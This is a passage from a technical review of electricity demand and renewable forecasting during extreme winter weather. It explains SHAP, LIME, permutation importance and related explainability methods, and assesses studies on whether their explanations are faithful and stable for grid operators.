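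What operators understood at the time is even harder to recover. In its review, PJM asked what had happened and why, and deliberately did not ask who had failed to act. This encourages staff to speak openly, but it can leave out who doubted a forecast, when, and why. PJM's section on the forecast error attributes the miss to the weather, the holiday and the limits of the training data, and one of its 30 recommendations was to look for ways to improve forecasting in extreme weather. PJM recorded the times of its calls for reserve to the minute, but the section on the forecast error does not describe how operators judged the forecast as the evening approached. A researcher could not tell from this record whether an operator had trusted a wrong number or had doubted it but lacked a better one.

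### When staff correct the forecast by hand

During Elliott, staff at some of the eight operators changed their forecasts by hand to make them more realistic. Two utilities, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, used an "adder", which is extra demand included to allow for forecast error. These two had the lowest average errors of the eight for 24 December. If adders had no effect and the ranking were random, these two would have the lowest errors one time in 28.

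The inquiry's ranking is weak evidence for adders in general. It compared utilities with different customers and weather, and did not compare each utility's forecast with and without its adder. It also covered only one day, when nearly all the forecasts were too low and almost any increase would have helped. If a forecast is *e* megawatts too low and staff add *a* megawatts, the error changes from *e* to |*e* − *a*|, which is smaller whenever *a* is less than 2*e*. If the forecast is already too high, the adder increases the error by *a* megawatts.

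PJM's two storms show how much the effect of a fixed adder depends on the day. If PJM had added 5,000 MW to its forecast whenever severe cold was coming, its miss on 23 December 2022 would have fallen from about 9,000 to 4,000 MW, but its miss during Fern would have grown from at least 7,000 to at least 12,000 MW. A fixed adder cannot be expected to make the forecast more accurate on average. It may still be worth having as extra reserve, since a shortage usually costs more than an unneeded plant. Its value then depends on the shortages it prevents and the money it costs.

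The two utilities also disconnected customers, despite their more accurate forecasts. LG&E/KU's cuts lasted about four hours and peaked at over 300 MW, while Santee Cooper cut 86 MW for 17 minutes (FERC, 2023). The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023), citing the federal inquiry and the utility's own report, attributed the Kentucky blackouts to failed plants and to the loss of imports and shared reserve. A better demand forecast can give staff time to look for more power, but neighbouring utilities had little to sell during this storm.

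Staff can also keep applying a correction after the conditions that justified it have changed. Before 2022, PJM tended to overestimate demand over the winter holidays, so its forecasting staff changed their procedures to counter this. The change made sense for ordinary holidays, but if it lowered the forecasts for 23 and 24 December, it added to the miss. If staff made the correction outside the neural network, an operator would need to see it listed separately, with its size and the reason for it.

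PJM's operators also acted on their doubts without changing the forecast. They knew that the extreme weather made demand on 24 December uncertain, and they expected some plants to fail, so they committed about 6,000 MW more than the day-ahead market had, to cover expected demand and reserve. This was in effect a partial override, but a study that counted only changes to the forecast would miss it and wrongly show that staff had accepted the forecast as it stood.

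The reports on Elliott leave open how often staff adjust forecasts, by how much, and how often they are right. A grid operator could find out by saving the model's forecast before anyone changes it, along with the final forecast, the time and the reason. For each hour, the benefit of the adjustment is

|model forecast − actual| − |final forecast − actual|

which is positive when staff reduced the error and negative when they increased it. The record would have to include quiet days, because staff who make a few excellent corrections in storms may also make hundreds of small, harmful ones in mild weather. Sorting the results by the reason given would show which kinds of knowledge improve the forecast, such as news of closures, experience of similar cold, or a general feeling that the number is too low. If the operator then displayed explanations for some forecasts and not for others, the same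 record would show whether they led staff to make better corrections.

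## Methods that explain a forecast after it is made

A grid operator that wants to show explanations beside its forecasts would probably use a post-hoc method such as SHAP or LIME. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of explanations for demand, price and renewable forecasts, and found that 62% of them used post-hoc methods, mainly SHAP. Only 23% reported how much computing the explanations took, although this matters in a control room that receives a new forecast every few minutes.

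Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one forecast, such as the 34,000 MW for 18:00 tomorrow, and global if it describes how the model behaves on average over many hours. A control-room operator deciding whether to start a plant needs a local explanation. Forecasting staff who are choosing or retraining a model can often use a global one.

### Average behaviour: permutation importance and partial dependence

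Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's forecasts become when one input is scrambled. Staff run the model on past data and record its error. Then they shuffle the temperatures among the hours, so that a July afternoon may get a January temperature, and run the model again with everything else unchanged. They repeat the shuffle *K* times and calculate

*I*ⱼ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *E*ⱼₖ − *E*

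where *E* is the original error and *E*ⱼₖ is the error after the *k*th shuffle of input *j*. If shuffling the temperatures raises the error from 600 to 1,500 MW, temperature has an importance of 900 MW.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's errors grow when the values of one input are shuffled. The score summarizes many forecasts and doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, so staff cannot tell from it whether cold raised or lowered a particular forecast. They also need the actual demand to calculate the errors, so they cannot use the method on tomorrow's forecast. If a model takes in both the air temperature and a "feels-like" temperature, shuffling one may add little error because the model still has the other, so both can look unimportant.

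Partial dependence shows how the average forecast changes with one input. To find its value at −3°C, staff set the temperature to −3°C in every past hour, leave the other inputs alone, and average the resulting forecasts:

PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, *r*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the forecasting model, *v* is the chosen value of input *j*, and *r*ᵢ is all the other inputs in past hour *i*. Repeating the calculation for other temperatures gives a curve. In a made-up example, the curve might rise by 120 MW for each degree of cooling from 10°C to 5°C, and by 300 MW for each degree below that. Staff could compare the curve's shape with a plot of actual demand against temperature, like PJM's.

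Partial dependence is also global, and its averaging can mislead. If a one-degree drop in temperature adds 400 MW at 18:00 and nothing at 03:00, the average over those two hours is 200 MW, which is wrong for both. To explain a single forecast, such as the one for 18:00 tomorrow, staff can draw the curve with the other inputs fixed at their values for that hour.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one forecast

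LIME is a local method. A program makes many altered copies of tomorrow's inputs, for example with the temperature a degree higher or yesterday's demand 500 MW lower, and runs the forecasting model on each. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results. The program chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ_z π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f*(*z*) is the black box's forecast for copy *z*, π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps *g* short. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

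Suppose the bent curve above also holds for 18:00 tomorrow, when the temperature will be −3°C. With copies close to −3°C, LIME would give about 300 MW per degree. If the copies ranged up to 10°C, LIME would fit one straight line to both parts of the curve and give a figure between 120 and 300 MW per degree. The user decides how far the copies range, so two careful analysts could get different explanations of the same forecast.

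Arabzadeh and Frank's review includes a study that used LIME to justify a neural network's demand forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. Another study in the review used LIME to make heatmaps for the operators of district heating and cooling systems.

### SHAP: sharing out the 34,000 MW

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In a forecast, the inputs take the place of the participants. SHAP calculates how much the forecast changes when each input becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

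Suppose that the model behind the 34,000 MW forecast has only two inputs, tomorrow's temperature and yesterday's load (yesterday's demand), and gives these results:

| Inputs known | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30,000 |
| Temperature only | 33,000 |
| Yesterday's load only | 32,000 |
| Both | 34,000 |

If the temperature becomes known first, it adds 3,000 MW and yesterday's load then adds 1,000 MW. If yesterday's load comes first, it adds 2,000 MW and the temperature adds another 2,000 MW. The attributions are the averages:

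temperature: (3,000 + 2,000) / 2 = 2,500 MW

yesterday's load: (1,000 + 2,000) / 2 = 1,500 MW

Together they make up the 4,000 MW between the starting value and the forecast. For *n* inputs, the attribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

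The operator who expects a cold front now knows that tomorrow's temperature raised the model's forecast by 2,500 MW. If the attribution had been near zero, the operator would have had reason to check whether the weather input included the front. But the 2,500 MW is measured from an average over past conditions, and tomorrow might have been cold even without the front. To isolate the front's effect, staff would have to rerun the model with the temperatures they would expect without it. If that run gave 33,400 MW, the front would account for only 600 MW of the forecast, and the operator's case for a higher figure would look stronger.

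The operator also cannot read the total effect of cold from the temperature line alone. Temperature and yesterday's load add 3,000 and 2,000 MW separately but only 4,000 MW together, so 1,000 MW of their effects overlaps. One likely reason is that yesterday was also cold, which would have raised yesterday's load. Shapley's rule gives each input half of the overlap, so some of the 1,500 MW for yesterday's load may also be due to cold.

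Staff also choose the starting value. If they averaged over winter evenings instead of the whole year, it might be 33,000 MW, and the attributions for the same forecast would add up to only 1,000 MW. Either way, SHAP explains the gap between the forecast and an average, while the operator is asking about the gap between 34,000 and 36,000 MW. The attributions also don't show whether the temperature forecast is right, whether 2,500 MW is enough for such cold, or how likely 36,000 MW is.

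### Running a model with an input missing

Most neural networks cannot run with the temperature left blank, so SHAP programs usually fill the gap with temperatures from past data, run the model many times and average the results. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can create impossible cases, such as 30°C in winter, or a Monday midnight followed by Friday noon. The model's training data included nothing like these cases, so its output could be almost anything.

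The number of combinations also doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four, as in the table, and 13 need 8,192. For the 2,184 inputs in the Karlsruhe study described below, the number of combinations has 658 digits. Programs therefore try only a sample of the possible orders, which makes the attributions approximate.

Gradient-based methods reduce the work by using the network's slopes, meaning how fast the forecast changes with each input. A computer can calculate all the slopes for one forecast in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. The simplest attribution multiplies each slope by the input's distance from a reference value. On the bent curve, the slope at −3°C is 300 MW per degree, and the distance from a reference of 10°C is 13 degrees, which gives 3,900 MW. Yet the curve rises by only

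5 × 120 + 8 × 300 = 3,000 MW

between those temperatures. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along the whole path from the reference to the actual input. GradientSHAP goes further and averages over many reference cases drawn from past data:

φᵢ = average over *x*′ and α of (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

where *x* is the set of inputs for the forecast, *x*′ is a randomly chosen past case, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the path between them. The method suits neural networks but not decision trees, like those ERCOT uses to forecast battery charging, because a tree's output moves in flat steps with no useful slope.

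SHAP and the gradient methods are local, meaning they explain one forecast at a time. To rank the inputs by overall importance, researchers usually average the absolute values of the attributions over many forecasts.

### From eight minutes to less than a second

Hertel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, changed the forecasting model so that it could run with inputs missing. Their SHAPformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. During training, they randomly hid each group of inputs half of the time, so the model learned to forecast from the rest. They can then find the forecast without temperature by hiding the temperature, without supplying substitute values. The explanation is only partly post-hoc, because a utility would have to train a new model this way and could not apply the technique to the network it already runs.

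They tested it on hourly demand from 2015 to 2019 in the area of TransnetBW, a German transmission operator. The model used the previous week's demand, the calendar, temperature and precipitation to forecast demand for each of the next 168 hours. Over the last six months of the data, its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 265.9 MW. An ordinary transformer did about 1% better, at 263.1 MW. The error was 553.7 MW for linear regression and 652.3 MW for repeating the previous week's demand. The weather data came from a reconstruction of past weather, not from forecasts made at the time, so every model that relied on the weather would probably have larger errors in daily use.

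The team also timed three ways of explaining one week-long forecast:

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with 2,184 separate inputs | 4,368,000 model runs | 484 seconds |
| Sampling, with 13 groups of inputs | 26,000 model runs | 3.5 seconds |
| SHAPformer, with 13 groups of inputs | 8,192 combinations | 0.6 seconds |

Eight minutes is short enough for a day-ahead forecast but too long for one that changes every five minutes. Most of the reduction in computing time came from grouping the inputs, which a utility could also do with its existing neural network. SHAPformer was about six times faster still and covered every combination instead of a sample, but it took longer to train than the other transformer-based models.

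Demand in the previous week had the largest attributions, followed by the day of the week and the hour. Temperature, month and holidays mattered less, and precipitation hardly mattered. The ordinary transformer was almost equally accurate, but its attributions, which the team calculated by sampling, were much lower for past demand and higher for the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the two models had learned different patterns. Part of the difference could also come from the explanation methods, because the comparison changed both the model and the method used to explain it.

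In one of their examples, a forecast starting on 17 December 2019, the holiday input raised predicted demand on ordinary weekdays, while the month input strongly lowered it. The model had apparently learned to treat low demand as normal for December and a December day without a holiday as an exception. The two attributions make sense together, but an operator who saw only "holiday: +500 MW" (an invented figure) on a working day might suspect a fault.

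The researchers did not report a trial with operators. In *Explainable AI for Energy Systems*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study's 2026 publication in *Nature Communications*, one of them describes the work as a basis for using such methods in practice in future.

### Too many attributions to read on shift

A forecasting model usually treats each past hour of each variable as a separate input and each future hour as a separate output. Every output has an attribution for every input. Without grouping, the TransnetBW model would have 2,184 × 168 = 366,912 attributions for a one-week forecast. Dividing the inputs into 13 groups would leave an operator interested in one evening hour with 13 numbers to read.

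Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, faced the same problem with wind power. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs in time order, to forecast the next 24 hours of output from the previous 48. That gives 48 × 24 = 1,152 attributions per variable. The seven variables they discuss (site, power, wind speed, wind direction, temperature, hour and month) therefore have 8,064 attributions for one site and one day.

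They summarized these numbers in heatmaps, which show importance by past hour or by forecast hour, and in a chart of the ten most important individual inputs. For some plots, they kept only the most recent hours and summed the attributions across all 24 forecast hours.

If temperature adds 200 MW at 08:00 and subtracts 200 MW at 14:00, its attributions sum to zero, and temperature seems not to matter. Ignoring the signs avoids this cancellation, but staff then cannot see whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. An operator worried about 18:00 would do better to keep that hour separate and add up the attributions over the 48 past hours, which would leave seven numbers with their signs.

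Southam and colleagues used a wind dataset published by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and chose sites in Washington, New York, Iowa and Texas. They trained the model on data from 2008 to 2010 and kept the 2012 data for testing. They explained 300 test cases using 5,000 background cases. They did not report the model's accuracy, so a reader cannot judge whether its forecasts were good enough to be worth explaining. They also did not report how long the explanations took to compute, although they cite an earlier study on classifying maritime data in which GradientSHAP took about 13% as long as a related method.

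The latest power reading was the most important input for the first seven hours of the forecast, and the identity of the site was the most important after that. Southam and colleagues conclude that wind models should include the site as an input. The result may also reflect the lack of a weather forecast among this model's inputs, which described the past 48 hours. Once the latest reading was out of date, the model had little information beyond what was typical for the site and the season. An operator who saw that the site was the most important input to tomorrow afternoon's forecast would have good reason to treat that forecast as little better than a seasonal average.

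The paper offers physical reasons, such as stable air in warm weather, for many other patterns, but the attributions cannot confirm these explanations. The authors acknowledge that air-pressure data might have helped and that interpreting the plots takes considerable expertise. They did not test the plots with grid operators.

### Using SHAP to improve a Texas demand model

Tirupati and Fu suggested that explanations could help ERCOT's staff build more accurate models, but they did not test this. Bhupatiraju and Ahn (2025) did, in *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region*. Ahn works at ERCOT. The SCENT region covers south-central Texas, including Austin and San Antonio. They trained several models on hourly demand and weather data from 2016 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024.

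Bhupatiraju and Ahn used SHAP to identify a plausible weakness in XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees. The month input lowered the model's forecasts of January peaks because January demand had historically been lower than demand in other months. After they added inputs that respond to heatwaves and sudden jumps in demand, XGBoost's average error fell from about 3.2% to 0.79%, and that of LightGBM, a similar model, fell from 5.26% to less than 1%.

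The improvement may be too good to be true. One of the new XGBoost inputs measures how far demand has jumped above its recent average:

spike = (current load − 24-hour mean) / (24-hour mean + 1)

If "current load" means demand in the hour being forecast, the spike input reveals that demand to the model. With a 24-hour mean of 9,000 MW and a spike of 0.1, the model could calculate demand as 9,000 + 0.1 × 9,001, or about 9,900 MW. But nobody could calculate the spike without already knowing that demand. The paper says that several other inputs were shifted by an hour, in one case explicitly to prevent such leaks, but it mentions no shift for current load in this formula. Linear regression, whose listed new inputs do not include the spike, improved only from 5.37% to 4.74%.

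After the change, SHAP ranked the spike among XGBoost's most important inputs. Bhupatiraju and Ahn took this as a sign that the model was now responding to real-time conditions. A more suspicious analyst might have asked whether the input would be available when the forecast was due. The ranking was useful evidence in either case, but an analyst had to know what to look for to interpret it.

The paper's method is meant to forecast demand up to a year ahead, but several inputs use demand from 24 or 48 hours earlier. To forecast next summer's demand, staff would have to replace those values with earlier forecasts, and the errors could build up.

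Bhupatiraju and Ahn gave no explanations for their neural networks, which had average errors of 1.21% and 1.14%. They dropped SHAP for these models because the results were unstable. They also gave no computing times and did not report any use by control-room operators.

### Explanations for extreme weather

Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, designed their explanations for control rooms. They combined two neural networks to forecast ERCOT's demand one hour ahead, using hourly demand from 2018 to 2025 and readings from three Texas weather stations. During training, they penalised forecasts that strayed too far from the usual relationship between temperature and demand or jumped implausibly from one hour to the next. The average error was 1.18% (713 MW) in 2024 and 2025, and 2.07% for 142 events that a filter flagged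 as extreme.

Their way of combining explanations could be useful to operators who blend models. The final forecast gives 38% of the weight to one network and 62% to the other, and SHAP attributions can be blended with the same weights. If the networks attribute 1,000 and 2,000 MW to temperature, the combined figure is

0.38 × 1,000 + 0.62 × 2,000 = 1,620 MW

New England or PJM could in principle explain a weighted blend of neural networks like this, if the attributions used the same background data.

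On normal days, past demand had the largest attributions, followed by the hour and air temperature. In the extreme events, temperature ranked first, and its average attribution was 1.8 times as large as on normal days. Wind speed rose from seventh to fourth, and precipitation from eighth to sixth.

Some of this increase is expected, because the filter selected hours when demand was far from its median for the surrounding month. Forecasts for those hours also tend to be further from the average, so the attributions have a larger difference to account for. That would not explain why wind speed overtook other inputs, so the change in ranking is more informative than the change in size, though it still describes only the model.

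The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its abstract says that temperature dominates in normal conditions, but the detailed results rank past demand first. Abubakkar and colleagues also suggest that a dashboard would flag wind speed and precipitation as the main drivers during a cold front, although temperature ranked first in their extreme events. An operator given the wrong summary could check the wind forecast when the temperature forecast mattered more.

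The short forecast horizon also limits the benefit. The paper describes an operator who receives a warning 24 hours before a cold front and wants to know why, but its model forecasts only the next hour. An hour's warning would be too late to start the eight-hour plant in the earlier example. The paper does not say how long an explanation takes to compute. No control room had used the system, and the paper proposes a pilot to test whether it improves operators' response to extreme events.

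### Explained reserve recommendations in Great Britain

The closest example to control-room use is a project on setting reserve. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, wanted machine learning models to recommend how much reserve to hold, and its control room insisted that any recommendation come with an explanation. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* lists the £400,000 project, which began in May 2021, as complete.

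A public report from NESO (2024) gives global feature importance separately for models that run six hours ahead, at 08:00 the day before and at 11:00 the day before. Staff could use these results to check what each model generally relies on, but they would need a local explanation to question a particular recommendation.

The project also built a dashboard for the engineers who balance the grid. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, the contractor's own account, describes a display that shows the current level of risk and explains the models' output. Engineers can change the recommended reserve and see how the risk changes. This helps them judge what would happen if they overrode the recommendation, which attributions do not show. The contractor estimates that the system could save more than 300 MW of reserve in each half-hour period. That estimate covers the whole system,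 so it does not measure how much the explanations contributed. According to the Energy Networks Association, a follow-up project will build explainable models for different parts of the country, because reserve needs vary by location.

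## Tests of whether the explanations are accurate

Forecasting staff can check a forecast of 34,000 MW against actual demand a day later, but they cannot check an attribution such as "temperature: +2,500 MW" this way because no meter records how much of a forecast came from temperature. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025), a paper from education research, describes the faithfulness of post-hoc methods as difficult to measure with certainty, because most of them work only from a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness. They also test stability, meaning whether an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained or the inputs change slightly.

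An explanation can pass an easy test and still be wrong. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, score SHAP by whether its attributions add up to the model's output:

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between output and sum) / (variance of the output)

In the earlier example, 2,500 MW for temperature and 1,500 MW for yesterday's load add up to the required 4,000 MW and score a perfect 1. But a split of 500 MW and 3,500 MW would also score 1. The formula detects errors from rough sampling, but not credit given to the wrong input.

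### Removing an input and retraining

The true importance of each input to a forecast is not available to check explanations against, so Liao, Fang and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *Can we trust explainable artificial intelligence in wind power forecasting?* They trained a model on all inputs and recorded its error on test data. Then they removed one input, trained a new model on the rest, and recorded the error again. They took the increase in error as the "real" importance of that input.

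The study used two years of hourly wind data from a 2014 forecasting competition to forecast wind power output 24 hours ahead. The four inputs were the forecast wind speed and direction at heights of 10 and 100 metres. The study tested three neural networks (a simple one called an MLP and two recurrent ones, LSTM and GRU) and three models built from decision trees.

Four metrics compared each method's importance scores with the reference. If *R*ᵢ is the reference importance of input *i*, *A*ᵢ is the method's score and *M* is the number of inputs, the first two are

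mean absolute difference = (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*R*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ|

mean squared difference = (1/*M*) Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ)²

The other two compare only the order of the inputs. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of inputs and counts the pairs that the method puts in the same order as the reference (*n*c) and in the opposite order (*n*d). Spearman's uses the difference *d*ᵢ between an input's two ranks:

Kendall = (*n*c − *n*d) / [*M*(*M* − 1)/2]

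Spearman = 1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / [*M*(*M*² − 1)]

Both coefficients equal 1 for identical rankings and average about 0 for random ones. Four inputs make six pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly has a Kendall coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The mean absolute differences were as follows, with lower numbers meaning closer agreement:

| Model | Permutation importance, all hours | Partial dependence, all hours | SHAP, all hours | SHAP, single forecasts | LIME, single forecasts |
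|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| LSTM | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| GRU | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.335 | 0.340 |
| LightGBM | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| XGBoost | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.346 |
| Random forest | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.396 | 0.360 |

Over all hours, permutation importance came closest to the reference for the neural networks, and SHAP came closest for the tree models. All three global methods ranked the four inputs in the reference order for every model.

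The results for single forecasts were much weaker. So were those on a second data set, from the Swiss wind farm Juvent, which had different weather inputs. These are the Kendall coefficients:

| Model | SHAP, single forecasts | LIME, single forecasts | SHAP, Juvent, all hours | Permutation importance, Juvent, all hours | Partial dependence, Juvent, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.476 | 0.435 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
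| LSTM | 0.437 | 0.431 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRU | 0.485 | 0.456 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| LightGBM | 0.451 | 0.459 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| XGBoost | 0.410 | 0.442 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Random forest | 0.355 | 0.363 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A coefficient of 0.485 means that about 74% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.355 means about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. For one randomly chosen LSTM forecast, SHAP ranked wind speed at 10 metres second and LIME ranked it last.

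Liao and colleagues found "similar patterns" in the Juvent data, and the same methods again performed best. But the rankings were no longer perfect, and two were no better than a guess. The methods may therefore have succeeded on the first data set in large part because it had only four inputs, one of them clearly the most important.

### Does retraining measure the original model?

Wind speed at 10 metres came last in the reference ranking, yet it was one of the top two inputs when Liao and colleagues ranked them by their simple correlation with output. It probably came last because wind speeds at 10 and 100 metres rise and fall together, so a model trained without one can learn almost as much from the other. Retraining shows whether a new model could forecast well without an input, which would help forecasting staff decide which weather data to buy, but it does not show how much the original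 model relied on that input.

For single forecasts, the researchers kept the original model, changed each input slightly, and measured the average change in forecast error. This method has a different weakness if the error is absolute. Suppose a model forecasts 60 MW and actual output is 50 MW, an error of 10 MW. If small changes to the wind speed move the forecast to 55 or 65 MW, the errors are 5 and 15 MW, which still average 10 MW. Wind speed would appear unimportant, although changing it moved the forecast both times. Using squared errors avoids this problem.

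*NVExplain* (2026) describes a test that needs neither retraining nor the actual outcome. It replaces the past values that an explanation ranks highest with average values and measures how far the forecast moves, then does the same with the lowest-ranked values. If the ranking is faithful, replacing the highest-ranked values should move the forecast much more. The test examines the model that made the forecast, but the average values, like the values SHAP fills in, can create combinations of inputs that the model never saw in training.

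*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) instead turns each method's explanations into a simple predictor and checks how well that predictor reproduces the black box's output. On data from outside the energy sector, SHAP did best and LIME worst. However, LIME's score changed by more than 0.2 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) depending on how the researchers built the predictor, while SHAP's changed by only 0.025. In the wind study, LIME had come closer than SHAP for single forecasts from tree models. An operator choosing an explanation method could therefore reach different conclusions from different tests.

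### The Porto solar plant

Khan and colleagues tested how explanations respond to redundant inputs. They forecast the hourly output of a 16.32 kW solar plant in Porto, Portugal, one day ahead. They trained their models on data from May 2013 to June 2015 and tested them on the following year. The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the plant's capacity:

| Forecasting method | Error |
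|---|---|
| Neural network | 11.61% |
| Extra Trees | 11.62% |
| XGBoost | 11.66% |
| Random forest | 11.71% |
| LightGBM | 11.79% |
| Linear regression | 12.32% |
| Linear regression on forecast sunlight alone | 14.10% |
| Assuming that cloudiness stays as it was 48 hours earlier | 22.74% |

The neural network beat linear regression by 0.71 percentage points, or about 0.12 kW. Adding inputs such as the sun's position and recent output to the basic weather data made a bigger difference, improving the tree models by about 2.8 points.

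Khan and colleagues ran SHAP on LightGBM rather than the neural network because LightGBM was quick to explain and almost as accurate. SHAP can calculate exact attributions for tree models, so sampling errors cannot account for the results. But the study does not show directly how the neural network's attributions would have behaved.

The researchers first retrained LightGBM on five periods, each adding more recent data to the one before. The SHAP rankings had a mean Kendall coefficient of 0.89 and a minimum of 0.83, and the top three inputs never changed. The 21 inputs form 210 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.89 means about 12 pairs changed order. Some of this stability is expected because the five models shared much of their training data.

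They then removed four inputs that largely repeated others. Two were alternative measures of forecast sunlight. Another was clear-sky irradiance, the sunlight that would reach the plant without clouds, and the last was the ratio of forecast to clear-sky sunlight. The error barely moved, from 11.79% to 11.85%, or about 10 watts. The average size of the attributions changed much more:

| Input | All inputs (kW) | Four inputs removed (kW) |
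|---|---|---|
| Forecast sunlight, hourly mean | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Clear-sky irradiance | 0.55 | removed |
| Low cloud | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Time of year | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Solar elevation | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Output at the same hour two days earlier | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Solar elevation, the height of the sun above the horizon, rose from tenth place to second. The model needs a measure of how much sunshine is possible at each hour, and either clear-sky irradiance or solar elevation can provide it. An analyst who saw only the first set of attributions might have concluded that solar elevation hardly affects solar power.

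Permutation importance would not have prevented this mistake. On the full model, it ranked the same three inputs highest, in the same order as SHAP, and gave solar elevation an importance of only 0.02 kW. Two methods can agree because both describe the same model correctly, but their agreement doesn't show that another equally accurate model would use the same inputs.

### Identical forecasts, different attributions

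A made-up example with two simple models shows the cause. Suppose two thermometers always give equal readings, *x* and *y*, in degrees below average. One model forecasts extra demand, in hundreds of megawatts, as 2*x*, and the other as *x* + *y*. On an evening five degrees colder than average, both forecast an extra 1,000 MW. Past data cannot show which model is better, because the two models have always given the same forecast.

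With past readings, which average zero, in place of a missing input, SHAP gives these attributions:

| Model | Thermometer *x* | Thermometer *y* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | +1,000 MW | 0 MW | +1,000 MW |
| *x* + *y* | +500 MW | +500 MW | +1,000 MW |
| 5*x* − 3*y* | +2,500 MW | −1,500 MW | +1,000 MW |

All three explanations are faithful to their models. With 5*x* − 3*y*, an operator would see a cold reading from one thermometer apparently lowering demand, although the forecast is the same as before.

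In the same example, a retraining test can give a correct explanation a poor score. If staff remove *x* from the 2*x* model and retrain it, the new model can use 2*y* and forecast just as well. The test would then give *x* an importance of zero, even though SHAP correctly attributes the original model's forecasts entirely to *x*.

The differences between the models matter if the thermometers disagree. Suppose that *x* breaks and reports average temperature while *y* still reads five degrees below average. The 2*x* model adds nothing for the cold, *x* + *y* adds 500 MW, and 5*x* − 3*y* subtracts 1,500 MW. An engineer could use the attributions to find which sensor failure would do the most damage to the forecast.

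Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing input with values that fit the known ones. If *y* is 5, the program sets *x* to 5 too. Each thermometer then gets 500 MW in all three models, so the attributions no longer depend on which model training happened to produce. But *y* now gets credit in the 2*x* model, even though that model doesn't use *y*. Southam and colleagues describe this as a choice between explanations "true to the model" and "true to the data". They chose GradientSHAP partly because it stays closer to the model.

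Staff can avoid much of the problem by adding up the attributions of related inputs, because the two thermometers together contribute 1,000 MW in every version. Southam and colleagues cite a study of heat demand in Warsaw in which Białek and colleagues grouped their temperature inputs for this reason.

In the Texas demand model of Abubakkar and colleagues, past demand ranked first over the whole test period, air temperature second and "feels-like" temperature third. The two temperatures carry much of the same information, so grouping them might have put them ahead of past demand.

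### Stability and disagreement between methods

Abubakkar and colleagues tested the stability of their SHAP rankings by changing the past cases that SHAP uses for comparison 20 times, and reported a Kendall coefficient of 0.91. They used the same trained model each time. They had also trained each model from three random starting points, but reported only how much the accuracy varied across those runs. Their result therefore doesn't show whether an operator would see the same ranking after the next routine retraining.

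Studies on other kinds of data give reason to check whether explanations of grid forecasts are accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models making equivalent predictions can have different SHAP attributions. It also describes earlier research in which SHAP and integrated gradients attributions changed when researchers retrained the same type of network from a different random start.

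Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, included energy data in a broader test of stability. They measured how far explanations moved after small changes to the inputs, the addition of redundant inputs, retraining, and gradual shifts in the data. Their score is

reliability = 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation)

so an explanation that never changes scores 1. The test data included Norwegian demand forecasts, brain recordings and images. Sengupta and colleagues report that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable.

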